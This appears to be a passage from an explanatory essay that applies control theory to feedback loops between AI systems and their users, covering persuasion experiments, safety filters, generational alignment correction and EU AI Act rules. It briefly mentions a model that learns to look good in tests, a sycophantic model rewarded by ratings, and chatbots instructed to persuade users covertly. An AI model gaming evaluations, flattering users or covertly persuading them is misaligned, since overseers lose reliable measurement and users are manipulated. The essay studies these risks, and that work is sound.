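A company could fit a model of its users and use the model's gain in the proof. *Kernel-based models for system analysis* (van Waarde and Sepulchre, 2021) shows how to build the required property into the fit. The method is a form of least squares with a penalty on complicated functions, and with suitable settings this penalty also limits the fitted model's incremental gain.

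The same method can produce passive models. It fits the transformed block (1 − R)/(1 + R), which has a gain of at most 1 when R is passive, and then converts the result back. If R multiplies its input by 3, like the drivers in the traffic example, the transformed block multiplies by −0.5. Building the property in matters because a model can describe experiments well and still lack it. All the experimental data on one current in nerve cells point to a monotone response, yet van Waarde and Sepulchre prove that the standard equations for it are not monotone.

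However, the guarantee applies to the fitted model, and real viewers may behave differently. If viewers' true sensitivity is 1.2 and the platform asks for a model with a gain of at most 0.8, the method will still return one. The only warning will be a poor fit to the data, so the platform would have to test the model against new experiments before relying on it.

Simulators can handle more complicated loops. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that simulates an AI system, the people who respond to it and the filter through which their actions return as data. It can also connect several AI systems, such as one that recruits drivers and another that attracts passengers. One function estimates how much an average round shrinks the difference between two runs. If rounds multiply differences by 1.5 or 0.3 with equal probability,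 the loop passes because the average factor, 0.9, is below 1. The test is stricter than necessary, since it rejects the earlier coin-toss loop, whose average factor is exactly 1.

For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, the toolkit relies on the ergodicity conditions described earlier. It assumes that people influence one another only in response to what the system broadcasts, which excludes many social networks. It also computes its contraction factor from a sample of simulated runs, so the result can reveal an unstable design but can't rule out a worse pair of starting points outside the sample.

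Proofs are hard even for small systems. Lippi's simulation has a single joint and a network of eight hidden units, yet Lippi reports that bounding the required constant over the whole operating range was intractable. The simulation instead limits the size of each training step, a rule of thumb that keeps learning slow compared with the joint's movement. Without the limit, the joint began to chatter. A platform could similarly cap how far each retraining moves its model, but the cap would not prove stability.

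### The gain depends on the input

A gain that a company measures under one kind of use can be misleading about another, as an experiment on chatbot persuasion shows. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed the chatbots of some randomly chosen participants to argue quietly against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Other participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

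Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had discussed basic income with the chatbot, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% of the covert group had never discussed it. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations on the researchers' combined attitude scale. If the people who never discussed the subject didn't change, the effect on the rest was about 0.057, still only a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. Even the people it reached received a weaker input, because the covert chatbot mentioned the subject only in passing and at most once per session.

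A second test supports this reading. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. If the company repeated the conversation every three weeks and the same share carried over each time, the total shift would approach 0.42 standard deviations.

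The loop gain relevant to a certificate depends on what the product can do. If the covert result corresponded to a gain of 0.05, open persuasion, with 21 times the effect, would correspond to 1.05. A company that used the smaller figure would have to guarantee that its chatbot never argues openly, and void the certificate if a new model does. The figure can also change between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in which persuasiveness varied among seven models, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

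Like the feed experiments, these studies measured only the users' half of the loop.

### Is control theory the right tool?

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that guarantees for advanced AI have to account for how people respond over time, because a harmless-looking output can lead to harm several steps later. For example, a chatbot might tell a child who asks for help preparing food to "take a bowl", and the child might then put a metal bowl in the microwave. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times, so it can't be traded off against usefulness.

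They propose a safety filter that checks each output before the person sees it. If the person could respond in a way that makes harm unavoidable, the filter makes the smallest change to the output that prevents this. In the example, it would specify a microwave-safe bowl. The guarantee holds within an "operational design domain", the conditions and behaviour that the designers assume. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, the domain limits each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack.

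A filter of this kind could make the video platform's certificate much simpler. Suppose the platform never releases a model whose predictions are more than 2.25 minutes from the baseline. With a sensitivity of at most 0.8 and disturbances of at most 0.2, viewing stays within 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 = 2 minutes of its baseline. This proof doesn't use the training gain, so it would hold even if that gain were 10. The filtered loop might never settle, and its predictions would be wrong if tastes changed by more than 2.25 minutes. But for a company that only needs boundedness, limiting what it releases is easier than proving a bound on the training gain.

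The filter still depends on the assumed sensitivity of 0.8. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that engineers without good models of people have usually assumed the worst, which makes machines too cautious. They say guarantees based on realistic models are still an open problem, and suggest using generative AI to simulate people. That might find dangerous responses that engineers would miss, but the guarantee would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

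Some alignment researchers want to apply feedback control to a larger loop, in which each AI model helps to build the next. They argue that developers can't make the first model's values exactly right but can measure and correct each generation. Suppose a model's behaviour deviates by m from what its developers intend, and each generation multiplies this deviation by 1.3 and adds an error of up to 0.1. Without correction, ten generations multiply the original deviation by almost 14. If the developers measure m and subtract half of it each time, the factor falls to 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the deviation ends up within 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, whatever its initial size.

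Critics reply that nobody can yet measure m reliably, and they are right that this matters. If the measurement always reads 0.1 too low, the loop settles with a true deviation of 0.25 even when nothing else goes wrong, and the correction can't remove it. A model that learned to look good in tests could make this error much larger, as the thumbs-up ratings did for the sycophantic model. Control theory would still help a developer with a perfect measurement, because the timing of the correction also matters. Critics overstate their case when they say such a developer could simply train on the measurement instead. If the correction uses the current generation's deviation, any strength between 0.3 and 2.3 stabilizes this example. If it uses the previous generation's, the strength must be between 0.3 and 1, and a stronger correction makes the deviation swing more and more widely. Developers can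 avoid the delay by finishing their tests before they train the next model.

Another objection is that control theory assumes smooth change, whereas models change in discrete jumps and may suddenly gain abilities. The theorems for retraining already work in rounds, so they can handle jumps in time. The environment can change too, since Hardt's result on fading first models, described earlier, allows the signal and the feedback to change every round. If the feedback coefficient never exceeds 0.9 in size, at most about 12% of an initial difference is left after 20 rounds.

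Jumps in people's response are a bigger problem because they make the incremental gain infinite, but a jump of limited size can be treated as a disturbance. In the earlier promotion example, the response has a gain of 0.5 except for a jump of 5 minutes at the threshold. Two runs of the loop can therefore end up at most 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 minutes apart, and the actual resting points, 6 and 12, are 6 minutes apart. The certificate no longer guarantees a single outcome, but it still limits how far apart the outcomes can be.

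This answers the objection for a recommender that a company retrains each week on new data, because the company can estimate the size of the jumps from past experiments. The answer is weak for a new generation of models with new abilities, because nobody has measured those jumps and no theorem limits their size.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act already covers retraining loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Under Article 15(4), developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such loop with suitable mitigation measures.

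The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it because technical standards and supervisory bodies were late. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that deploys a credit model in 2027 and keeps retraining it to the same design might therefore remain exempt. Video recommendation as such is not on the high-risk list.

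Article 15(4) sets no limit on loop gain and doesn't mention stability. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. The article itself is about bias, so a proof that a lender's decisions converge would not be enough if they converged to biased ones. Taori and Hashimoto's bound on how far a bias can grow, described earlier, is closer to what the rule requires.

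A technical standard could eventually make the duty more specific. The Commission must encourage the development of methods for measuring robustness, and the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA lists a European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still in development. If such a standard required a measured upper limit on the response to model changes, companies would have a reason to run the experiments needed to measure it.

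The research described in these sections contains no developer's upper bound on the loop gain of a deployed product, and neither do OpenAI's and Cursor's accounts of how they train on user feedback. Reviewing these sources falls well short of systematically searching developers' system cards and risk reports, so a bound could exist elsewhere.
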